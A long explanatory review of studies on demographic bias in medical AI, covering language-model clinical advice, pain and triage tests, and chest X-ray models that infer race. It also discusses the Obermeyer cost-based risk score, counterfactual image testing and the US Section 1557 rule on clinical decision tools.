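When Omar and colleagues pooled results across models, the models recommended advanced tests such as CT and MRI scans more often for patients labeled high-income and less often for those labeled low-income. This difference is clearly unjustified, because the models were asked what testing the patient needed and the symptoms were the same. It is harder to say which patient got the worse advice, since that depends on whether the scan was necessary.

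Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the published study also found that models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. LGBTQIA+ people have higher rates of depression on average, but that can't justify an excess this large. It could be a reason to ask such a patient about their mood when the complaint is vague, but not when they have a broken wrist. An unnecessary assessment can also do harm if it leads a doctor to blame physical symptoms on the patient's state of mind.

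The figure of six to seven times overstates the effect of the label, however, because it is measured against physicians' judgment. If a model orders too many assessments for everyone, some of the excess is unrelated to sexuality or gender identity. In the earlier round, the increases relative to unlabeled patients were smaller, such as 40.6% for transgender men in GPT-4o and 36.4% for bisexual patients in Qwen-2-72B. Those increases are still large for patients with the same symptoms.

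Whether homeless patients should be rated as more urgent is debatable. Someone who sleeps outdoors may have gone longer without treatment and may find it hard to come back if the illness gets worse. These are better reasons to admit the patient than to see them sooner, so the increase in admissions is easier to defend than the increase in urgency. Neither reason applies to every complaint. A system that followed them would raise the urgency of an infected wound but not of a sprained thumb, and an average over all cases can't show whether the models made that distinction.

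The models also rated Black patients as slightly more urgent, by less than two points on a 100-point scale in the pooled results. The difference has no apparent medical reason, but it is in the opposite direction from the usual worry that models will neglect Black patients.

A newer test casts further doubt on a medical explanation for the income effect. In *Sociodemographic Bias in LLMs’ Clinical Decision-Making for Dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 100 emergency cases of dizziness in 34 versions. Unlike in earlier tests, the models recommended imaging more often for low-income patients and referred homeless patients for mental health care less often. This reversal looks more like an unstable association than medical knowledge, though poverty might matter differently for dizziness than for other complaints. Demographic effects also shrank when the clinical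 information was clearer.

### Exam questions with a story attached

Exam questions have a known right answer, so a tester can tell which patient got the worse answer. In the latest version of FairMedQA, Xiao and colleagues tested twelve models on 4,806 variants of 801 questions. All twelve were more accurate when the patient belonged to a privileged group (white, male or high-income). The gap was about 3 percentage points for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and more than 19 for the worst model.

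These gaps are much larger than those researchers find when they change only a word or two. An earlier version of the paper compared FairMedQA with CPV, an older set of cases that swaps the patient's sex or race without adding a story. The table gives the accuracy gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Sex, CPV | Sex, FairMedQA | Race, CPV | Race, FairMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.5 | 16.9 | 1.1 | 20.1 |
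| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1.5 | 14.1 | 4.2 | 18.7 |

The stories are the most likely reason for the difference, though the two sets also draw on different cases. Xiao and colleagues instructed a language model to write "favorable" stories that made the correct answer more likely and "unfavorable" ones that made an incorrect answer more likely, if possible by hinting at another diagnosis. The stories could not change any medical facts or give away the answer. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then answered the question, and if the story had not changed its answer, the first model could rewrite the story up to two times.

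One of their examples concerns a man with bladder cancer whose chemotherapy has damaged his hearing. The question is how the drug attacks the cancer. In one version he is white, heterosexual and well-off, and a famous cancer center has explained his treatment carefully. In the other he is Black, bisexual and poor, he is confused about his treatment, and his insurance has ruled out some standard drugs. GPT-4o answered correctly for the first version and incorrectly for the second.

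Race is only one of several things that changed in this example, and the insurance detail could affect which drug the man received. GPT-4o still named the right drug, cisplatin, for both men. For the second man, it wrongly chose the way cisplatin damages hearing instead of the way it attacks cancer, apparently because of the irrelevant life story. This fault could hurt patients whose notes contain more about their social problems, but it isn't evidence that the model would treat a Black patient and a white patient differently if both had the same story. A tester could check that by running each story once with a Black patient and once with a white patient.

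Chance does not explain these gaps, because random changes in the answers would have favored each patient about equally often. In the earlier version of the test, GPT-4.1, from April 2025, answered 16.2% of the questions about race correctly only when the patient was white. Its accuracy gap was 14.9 points, so it must have answered about 1.3% correctly only when the patient was Black.

### A fifth of answers changed

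Chance is a much bigger problem for the result in *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026). *Beyond Accuracy* used 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of American licensing-exam questions, and added a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the start of each. The six phrases covered two sexes and three ethnic groups. Six models answered every version, and 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) differed from the answer to the original question. The models were GPT-4o mini and OpenBioLLM 8B from 2024, MedGemma 27B and a version of DeepSeek R1 from 2025, and GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 from 2026.

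The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, at which they can easily change an answer even when the question stays the same. In the study of clinical agents described earlier, the instability floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across models, so a rate of 20.3% could be mostly noise. Purkayastha and colleagues ran each original question ten times and could have estimated the floor from those runs, but they did not compare it with the rate for the prefixes.

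Many of the prefixes also made no sense. One question was about a 25-year-old woman with double vision, but one of its prefixes described the patient as a 45-year-old white man. MedGemma's answer changed for that version and for all three female versions, but not for the Black or Hispanic male ones. Another question, about the statistics of a research study, had no single patient for a prefix to describe. Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge that the age in the prefix could clash with the case. They describe the test as a stress test, not a measurement of the effect of race or sex.

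The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. The change rates for individual models range from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM and average 36%. Since each model answered the same number of questions, that average should equal the overall rate of 20.3%. The ranking is still informative, because the most accurate model, MedGemma (87.1%), changed its answers least often and the least accurate, OpenBioLLM (55.0%), changed them most often. A model that doesn't know the answer probably changes its guess more easily, whatever words are added.

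Some tests on similar questions have found no clear demographic gaps in accuracy. *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral* (2026) reports stable accuracy on 4,659 altered MedQA questions for Mistral 7B-Instruct, a small open model first released in 2023. But the test could reliably detect only differences of about 5.7 percentage points or more, so it could have missed gaps as large as those CPV found and the one FairMedQA found for GPT-5. In *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG*, the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, stayed between 69% and 71% when researchers changed the patient's gender or ethnicity.

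Exam questions are becoming less useful for this purpose because the best models now get nearly all of them right. Vals AI's *MedQA leaderboard* lists several models from 2025 and 2026 at over 96%. If a model averages 96% on equal numbers of questions about two patient groups, its scores for the groups can differ by at most 8 points (100% for one and 92% for the other). A hospital can learn little from a small gap on such a test about decisions with no answer key, such as whether to order a mental health assessment.

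### Pain treatment

Doctors treat pain unequally by race, so a model that has learned this disparity should rate Black patients' pain lower or offer them weaker drugs. Young and Matthews report that a 2021 test called Q-Pain found that GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) treated patients differently by race and gender. A later team gave 40 real hospital cases to GPT-4 and Gemini, presenting each case with every combination of race and sex, and found no effect on pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

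Young and Matthews then ran a much larger test in November 2026. It covered 17 models in 24 configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam from 2026. Most configurations answered the 50 Q-Pain cases, which were written by a clinician and ask whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. All 24 answered six more cases drafted by a language model. The researchers varied the patient among four races and two sexes, using either a label or a name, and compared the answers for each patient with those for a white man with the same case.

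None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests in the whole study. On the Q-Pain cases, the researchers also showed that almost every difference in pain ratings was smaller than a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale, which is much stronger evidence than failing to find a significant difference.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. The researchers could rule out only differences larger than about 16 percentage points in how often models offered an opioid. They might not have detected the gap if a model offered one to 90 of every 100 white men and 80 of every 100 equally ill Black men. More than half of the configurations tested on Q-Pain also offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room to offer it more often to anyone else.

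With a less strict correction, applied separately within each configuration, six differences remained, all favoring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek with its reasoning on offered an opioid to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. The clinician who wrote the cases had recommended an opioid in every one, so by that reference some white men were not offered pain relief they should have had. As with the coronary scan, the remedy would be to offer it to them too. Young and Matthews caution that departing from the reference answer does not necessarily mean worse care.

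A larger study, described in a newsletter by Patel, had similar results for race. Ten models answered questions about 1,000 cases of acute pain, each presented in 34 versions with a demographic label and one without. The models recommended more or stronger opioids for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients, even though they rated these patients as more likely to become addicted. A higher risk of addiction normally calls for more caution with opioids, so it can't explain these recommendations. The models also rated low-income and unemployed patients as higher risk, but recommended fewer opioids for them.

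In Young and Matthews's test, the choice of model affected treatment far more than the patient's race did. Depending on the configuration, the same white man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. This isn't unfair under the standard, because it affects every group alike. But a hospital that checked only for demographic effects could approve a model that gave nearly everyone too high a dose.

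### Triage, reasoning and wording

Results for emergency triage are more worrying, though the evidence is more limited. EQUITRIAGE, an earlier audit of five commercial models by Young and Matthews, found that changing the patient's gender changed the output in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. These rates alone don't show how many of the changes were random, or whether men or women were treated worse.

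Another triage study they cite judged changes in priority by what happened to the patients. Those outcomes help settle which answer was better, because giving a patient low priority was a clear mistake if that patient turned out to be seriously ill. Homelessness, age, substance use, a psychiatric history and frequent past visits led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. The result for homelessness makes the argument for treating it as a sign of urgency less reassuring, since a model can respond to a relevant fact in a harmful way.

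A model can also give different reasons for the same diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in 2025 by changing only the patient's pronouns, to "he", "she" or "they", in about 69,000 short cases. One leading model's explanations were very similar on average, scoring above 0.80 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. But in some cases the model cited different risk factors or guidelines, or listed the possible diagnoses in a different order, although its final diagnosis stayed the same. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because sex affects the risk of many diseases. The average is also little help in judging the few cases where the order of the list might determine which test a doctor runs first.

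Wording that carries no explicit demographic information can also affect models' advice. In the MIT experiment described at the start, typos and hesitant phrasing made GPT-4, from 2023, and three other models more likely to tell patients to manage at home. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit in which a single stigmatizing sentence shifted models toward less aggressive care. Effects like these harm some patients more than others, because people with limited English make more spelling mistakes and doctors write some patients' notes less kindly.

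### Why the results disagree

Most of these studies do not contradict each other, because they measured different things.

| Study | Models | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | Nine, from 2024 | Labels, including housing and sexuality | Differences in all nine, mainly in mental health referrals |
| Tessler and colleagues | Twelve, in a 2026 study | Similar labels, dizziness cases only | Differences, some in the opposite direction |
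| Xiao and colleagues | Twelve, including GPT-5 (2025) | Background stories written to mislead or help | Accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 points |
| Purkayastha and colleagues | Six, from 2024 to 2026 | Prefixes that sometimes contradicted the case | 20.3% of answers changed |
| *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral* | Mistral 7B-Instruct (2023) | Demographic details in exam questions | No detectable gap |
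| Young and Matthews | 17, from 2024 to 2026 | Race and sex, by label or name | No significant difference across the study |

The attribute tested explains much of the difference between the studies' results. Omar and colleagues found their largest effects for homelessness, sexuality and gender identity, none of which Young and Matthews tested. Their effects for race were small, and Young and Matthews could not have detected an effect that small on opioids. In the triage study based on outcomes, homelessness also had harmful effects, while race did not. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race and paid less attention to housing. Or housing may be relevant to some decisions, and the models apply it to the wrong ones.

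The kind of decision also matters. An exam question describes enough symptoms to point to one answer, but whether a patient needs a mental health assessment is a matter of judgment when the case includes little about their mood. A label can affect the answer more when the clinical facts settle less, as Tessler and colleagues found when they varied the amount of clinical detail. Young and Matthews saw an extreme case in a pilot where the notes included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied that number every time, so the patient's race could not affect their answers. Young and Matthews removed the rating before the main test because it would have hidden any bias.

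That pilot also suggests a safeguard, which is making sure the record contains the fact the decision depends on. This works only if the fact is recorded accurately, and a nurse who doubts a patient's account of their pain may write down a lower pain score.

Newer models seem to do better on race, but the evidence for a trend is indirect. GPT-4 and most later models passed pain tests similar to one that GPT-3 failed, and GPT-5 had the smallest gap on FairMedQA. But the studies used different cases, prompts and statistics. Higher accuracy also shrinks gaps on exam questions, even if patient demographics influence the model as easily as before on questions it finds hard.

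Selective publication may also distort the overall picture. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, 22 of the 24 included studies found bias, but the reviewers warn that researchers publish negative results less often. A count of published studies is therefore a poor measure of how common bias is, and large studies that report null results in detail deserve more weight than a simple count gives them.

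Mentioning only a patient's race or sex usually has little effect on the medical answers of recent models, and when race does affect answers about pain care, it tends to favor Black patients. Information about housing, income, sexuality and gender identity has had larger effects, some of them clearly unjustified. The evidence on these attributes comes mostly from models released in 2024, so those tests need to be repeated on current models.

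### What reduces the differences

The simplest remedy is to remove demographic details before the model reads the case. Xiao and colleagues did this when they prepared their questions, replacing "man" with "patient" and deleting references to race and income. None of the five models they first tested answered the neutral versions significantly differently from the originals. But the researchers had already discarded every question in which race or sex might matter. Removing these details from every patient's case would hide the sex of a woman with abdominal pain, and the model's answer might omit pregnancy as a possible cause.

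Another approach is to leave the demographic details in and tell the model not to be biased. In the published version of the study by Omar and colleagues, this reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. The instruction didn't help in the remaining third, and some bias may remain in the cases where it did. Such an instruction can also make a model deny real differences between groups, as the research on difference awareness found, so a hospital that uses one should also test it on cases where the patient's sex or age ought to change the answer.

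*Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) compares several techniques for models that look up medical documents before answering. The techniques include asking the model to reason step by step, filtering with counterfactual versions of the question, rewording the prompt and taking a majority vote among several answers. Majority voting improved both accuracy and fairness.

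Voting removes random errors, so it helps most when the model is usually right. Suppose a model is correct 95% of the time for white patients and 85% of the time for Black patients. If it answers each case five times and the hospital uses the majority answer, accuracy rises to 99.9% and 97.3%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 2.5. On hard cases, however, voting can make a model less fair even as it becomes more accurate for both groups. If the model starts at 70% and 60%, voting raises accuracy to 83.7% and 68.3%, and the gap grows to about 15 points.

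Developers can also retrain the model, as Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti did in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (2024). They first measured bias by running cases on pain, treatment and triage many times while changing the patient's race and gender. They chose cases in which neither attribute should affect the answer. They then used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses to make the better ones more likely. A second model supplied guidance on what a good response looked like. The training reduced the differences between groups.

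The choice of cases limits what that result can show. A model trained only on cases where race and gender are irrelevant could learn to ignore them even when they matter, and it would score just as well on this test. The training for difference awareness described earlier included questions where group differences matter and questions where they don't. It improved a small model's overall judgment but also taught it some offensive explanations for correct answers.

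A third method adjusts the model's internal activations without retraining it. In the experiment on urinary tract infections in children, the method either lowered accuracy or barely narrowed the gap, depending on how the researchers made the pairs. That model estimated a single risk from a patient's record, so the method would have to be tested separately on a chatbot that answers any medical question.

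## Diagnostic models that read images and records

A diagnostic model may receive a chest X-ray without the patient's name, race or sex, so a tester has no demographic words to swap. The model can still respond to race or sex, because the image itself may reveal them.

A diagnostic model may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of disease. Suppose a hospital collects X-rays of men in intensive care and women at routine checkups, and 60% of the men and 20% of the women have fluid around the lungs. If a faint shadow is as common with fluid as without it, the best estimate for a patient with that shadow is still 60% for a man and 20% for a woman. A model that can detect breast tissue will learn to make these estimates. If it flags patients whose estimated chance of fluid is above 30%, it will flag a man with a faint shadow but not a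 woman with the same shadow. At a second hospital, where 40% of both sexes have fluid, it still won't flag women with faint shadows, even though their actual chance of fluid is above the threshold.

### Race in an X-ray

In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. A journal published the study in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author. The researchers measured success by AUC, here the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for being Black than it gives a randomly chosen patient of another race. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

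| Images | AUC for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, same source as the training images | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from other hospitals | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans, same source | 0.96 |
| Chest CT scans from other sources | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.92 |
| Hand X-rays | 0.91 |
| Mammograms | 0.84 |

Radiologists can't identify a patient's race from medical images, and the researchers could not find out how the models did it. Body mass index and breast density predicted race barely better than chance, with AUCs of at most 0.55 and 0.54 respectively, and the patients' diagnoses had an AUC of only 0.61. The models still predicted race with an AUC of 0.94 or higher after information about bone density was removed from chest X-rays, and they also worked on cropped and noisy images.

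Banerjee and colleagues were more concerned about how a diagnostic model might use a patient's race than about its ability to identify race from medical images. If a model used race to misdiagnose every Black patient, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell.

### Notes with race removed

Deleting race from written records doesn't stop a model from inferring it. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from nurses' notes on almost 58,000 Black and white patients in Boston and New York. Models could still tell the two groups apart, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. When 42 physicians read a sample of the Boston notes, they guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time.

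Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common in Black patients. Others suggested unequal care. Nurses mentioned redness and bruising more often for white patients, perhaps because they overlooked these signs on darker skin. They also more often described Black patients as "very demanding". Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73. Removing many more words would mean deleting diagnoses that doctors need.

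Adam and colleagues then simulated the consequences. They took real notes from equal numbers of Black and white patients, assigned half of the patients an invented condition that required treatment, and made treatment less common among the Black patients with the condition. They trained a model to predict treatment from the condition and the notes, with race redacted. When the gap in the training data was 10 percentage points, the model recommended treatment about 3 points less often for Black patients, and when the gap was 30 points, it did so nearly 10 points less often. The model reproduced only part of the bias, probably because it could not infer race perfectly, but its recommendations still differed by race despite the redaction.

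### A risk score that left out race

A model can also disadvantage a group without inferring who belongs to it. The best-known example is the algorithm that allocated extra care by predicting cost instead of need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their later costs and health. The algorithm used insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs, but its developers had excluded race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a program with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked doctors to consider the program for their patients above the 55th percentile.

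The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the score badly understated how sick Black patients were compared with white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

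The two findings are consistent because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work, distrust of the health system and bias among doctors.

Researchers simulated a fairer program by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on illnesses from the year after the score, which no hospital could know in advance, so a real program would achieve less. When the researchers trained new models, again without race as an input, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group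 if the model predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions.

Doctors' judgment did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from each score level at the actual enrollment rates.

A swap test would have found nothing wrong with this algorithm, because it had no race field. But the algorithm had the same fault as the visits-only model in the invented hospital, because race had already affected the patients' records. The program was for people with complex health needs, so there was no medical reason to rank an equally ill Black patient lower. Here, though, the developer could reduce the error without using race, by predicting illness instead of cost.

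### Containing race and using it

The internal features of a diagnostic model, meaning the numbers it computes from an image before giving an answer, can contain race without race affecting the answer. Suppose a model computes one number for fluid and another that happens to track race, then calculates

score = 3 × (fluid number) + 0 × (race number)

Anyone who examined the internal numbers could read off the patient's race, but changing the race number would never change the score.

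A common check for hidden demographics can't distinguish this model from a biased one. In this check, researchers freeze a trained disease model, remove its final layer and train a new layer to predict race from the internal features. Banerjee and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients this way, which they took as a sign that the model had implicitly learned to recognize race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that a network can score well on this check without having learned a link between race and disease. Their disease model scored 0.78 for Black patients, but so did a network trained only on everyday photographs, which had never processed a medical image. Even a network with random internal settings scored 0.67. The check mostly showed that X-rays contain information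 about race. In further tests, Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their disease model used race, but they warn that their methods could miss a weak effect.

Removing features from a model is a better test of whether it uses them. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, a 2026 study of software that uses pathology reports to identify a cancer's location, looked for internal features that helped predict both the location and the patient's race. It found few, and they mattered far more for predicting location than race. After the researchers removed them, the model's scores for white, Black and Asian patients changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. The results for smaller groups varied too much to be reassuring.

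### Who is wrongly called healthy

Researchers can compare a model's error rates across patient groups without access to its internals. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totaling 707,626 chest X-rays. They measured how often the models reported "no finding" for patients who had a disease. In a Boston collection, the models made this error more often for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those on Medicaid. Patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women, were often missed this way at even higher rates.

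The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models were too likely to label these patients healthy, not simply less accurate for them. In a collection from a research hospital, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates of missed diagnoses, though the sample of patients over 80 was very small.

These gaps do not prove that race or sex changed any patient's result. Glocker and colleagues studied similar models on the Boston collection and one from Stanford, where Black patients were five to eight years younger on average than the others. They resampled the test images so the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. The gap in wrong "no finding" results disappeared at Stanford and shrank in Boston. But the models remained worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients, so differences in age and disease rates explained only part of the problem.

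Poor images can also cause unequal errors. Suppose a model misses 10% of disease on images from a new X-ray machine and 30% on blurry images from an old one, whatever the patient's income. If 60% of poor patients and 20% of rich patients go to clinics with the old machine, the model misses

Poor patients: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%

Rich patients: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

Income has no effect on how the model reads an image, so removing a shortcut would not help. Buying a new machine would.

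Wrong labels are harder to detect. The developers of these collections used software to extract the labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in one group, a model that repeats their mistakes will appear accurate for that group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that the labels may already be biased before the models add to that bias, and resampling can't correct the labels.

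Large error gaps persist in newer systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on images and text. On the Boston X-rays, its rate of wrong "no finding" results differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Age changes how lungs look and which diseases are likely, so a gap between age groups is weaker evidence of an unjustified effect than a gap between racial groups. In pathology, about 29% of AI systems perform differently by sex, race or age, according to the 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*.

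### Generating the other X-ray

When a model reads text along with an image, testers can still change the patient's demographic details in the text. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, each in eight versions that varied the patient's race and sex. The researchers found ten significant differences in accuracy when they used a basic prompt, and none when they asked the models to reason step by step.

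Black patients had the lower accuracy in four of ten significant results, which the study calls disproportionate. With four racial groups, Black patients would have the lower accuracy in four or more of the ten results about a fifth of the time by chance, so this is weak evidence of bias against them. A written label may also contradict the image, for example if a tester labels a man's chest X-ray as a woman's.

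For models that read only the image, researchers generate a counterfactual one. The method in Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, has four steps:

1. Compress the X-ray into a set of numbers.
2. Adjust those numbers so that they carry as little information as possible about the patient's race or sex.
3. Generate a new X-ray from them with a different race or sex specified.
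4. Run the diagnostic model on the images and test whether its predictions differ.

In tests on artificial data, the method caught 96.1% of biased models and wrongly flagged 22.0% of fair ones. At those rates, if 10 of 100 models were biased, it would flag about 10 biased models and 20 fair ones. On real X-rays, it caught about 96% of strongly biased models and flagged about 15% of the least biased. It is therefore more useful for deciding which models to investigate than for concluding that a particular model is biased.

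The method assumes that an image can be separated into the patient's race or sex and other factors that are independent of it. That is doubtful for features such as lung size. If the generator turns a man's X-ray into a woman's, someone has to decide whether the lungs should be smaller, just as a tester who changes a patient's sex in a text has to decide whether to change a mention of the patient's husband.

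Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, generated 16 versions of each X-ray, covering two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. They measured how often a model's decision about fluid around the lungs on these versions differed from its decision on the original. For an ordinary model trained on Stanford images and tested in Boston, the decisions differed 14.3% of the time. When the researchers deliberately raised the model's score for every woman, this rate reached 24.3% at the largest increase. On Stanford images, a smaller increase barely changed the usual measure of prediction error (from 0.444 to 0.443) but raised the average error across the generated versions from 0.594 to 0.771.

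The flip rate was less sensitive to a bias the model had learned from data. The researchers discarded up to 95% of the training images of men with fluid and women without it, so being female became a strong predictor of fluid. The flip rate in Boston rose only from 14.3% for the ordinary model to 15.8%. Some of that 14.3% may come from flaws in the generated images rather than from sex or age.

Control images can help to separate these causes, much as changing a patient's eye color does in a text. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) studied a non-demographic shortcut, the view from which the X-ray was taken, by comparing predictions on original, counterfactual and control images. As the link between view and disease in the training data grew stronger, the models' accuracy declined gradually on real images but fell toward chance on images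 with the view changed.

| Test | What a bad result shows | What else could cause it | Why a good result may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic counterfactual images | The output changes when the generator changes race or sex | The generator changed something else, or the attribute is medically relevant | The generator may not reproduce the cue the model uses |
| Check for encoded demographics | The model's features contain race or sex | The model may give that information no weight | The bias may come from the prediction target, as with cost |
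| Error rates by group | The model fails one group more often | Age, disease rates, poor images or wrong labels | The labels may contain the same mistakes as the model |

Tests with synthetic images come closest to detecting an unjustified demographic effect, because researchers can change a patient's demographic attribute in the image and measure how the model's output changes. A doctor still has to judge whether that change was justified.

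### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Developers can often remove shortcuts, but the benefit may not last when the model is used elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays to detect three conditions or report "no finding". Models whose features contained more demographic information generally had larger gaps in error rates between groups. For age, the correlation was 0.82 in the "no finding" task. The correlation suggests, but can't prove, that the models were using this information.

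One method of removing shortcuts trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's internal features and penalizes the model when the prediction is correct. Another gives extra weight in training to the group with the worst results. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. These methods closed the gap with little loss of overall accuracy. But when predicting "no finding", fairer models tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual rates.

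Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere too, but the same was not true of fairness. Fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere were negatively correlated in five of the 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute, and only weakly correlated in three. In those five, choosing the fairest model in Boston would tend to give other hospitals a less fair one.

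In an earlier version of the paper, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), a model trained at Stanford wrongly labeled sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate there. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which created a 3.2-point gap.

Choosing the model with the least demographic information in its features gave fairer results at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups on the original data. This makes sense if shortcuts cause the unfairness, because the predictions of a model that does not use breast tissue as a cue do not depend on how many of a hospital's female patients are sick. The strategy would be a mistake for breast cancer, however, since sex directly affects the risk. Yang and colleagues say that a model's reliance on sex should then match its true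 causal effect. They also recommend that hospitals keep monitoring each group's results after they start using a model, because a model that was fair in the developer's tests may not be fair in a new setting.

### Making a model worse for everyone

A developer can equalize a model's errors between groups without helping anyone. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 sick patients, and a model misses 100 in the first group and 200 in the second. If the developer adds random errors to the first group's results until the model misses 200 there too, it meets equality of opportunity, which requires detecting the same share of sick patients in each group. But 100 more patients in the first group go undiagnosed.

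*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this leveling down and finds that many fairness measures encourage it, because they depend only on how performance is distributed between groups. It proposes measuring the harm people suffer instead. The same objection applies to canceling the richer patient's scan.

Sometimes the only way to equalize both missed disease and false alarms across groups is to level down, or make the model worse for the group it serves better. If a model separates sick from healthy patients better in one group at every threshold, no choice of thresholds will equalize both error rates at a useful level. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that a developer would have to level down by randomizing some results. They doubt that this is ethically desirable in medicine, where disease is harder to detect in some groups.

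To equalize only the missed cases, the developer could lower the threshold for the second group. The model would then find 100 more sick patients, with perhaps 150 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the follow-up test is cheap and safe. But two patients with identical findings could then get different results, as in the interpreter example, so the developer would need evidence that the same score means a higher risk in the second group.

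Improving the model for the second group avoids this trade-off. Yang and colleagues found that a gap can sometimes be narrowed while keeping accuracy high, at least at the hospital that supplied the data. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026) reports gains in both from computer-generated X-rays. If a gap remains because disease is harder to see in older patients' X-rays, the fairness standard doesn't require the hospital to make the model worse for younger patients. The hospital could have a radiologist recheck the older patients' images.

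## What anti-discrimination law requires

Since May 2025, American hospitals have had a legal duty to look for possible discrimination in many of the clinical tools they use. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation under Section 1557 that includes a rule on "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210).

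### The American rule on clinical tools

The rule has three parts, which AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities, § 92.210* reproduces in full. An organization must not discriminate through its use of these tools. It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The prohibition took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025.

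The full regulation on GovInfo defines a tool as anything, automated or not, that an organization uses to support clinical decisions. This includes AI, paper flowcharts, equations and the software insurers use to approve treatment in advance. The definition excludes software for tasks such as billing and scheduling, unless it affects clinical decisions.

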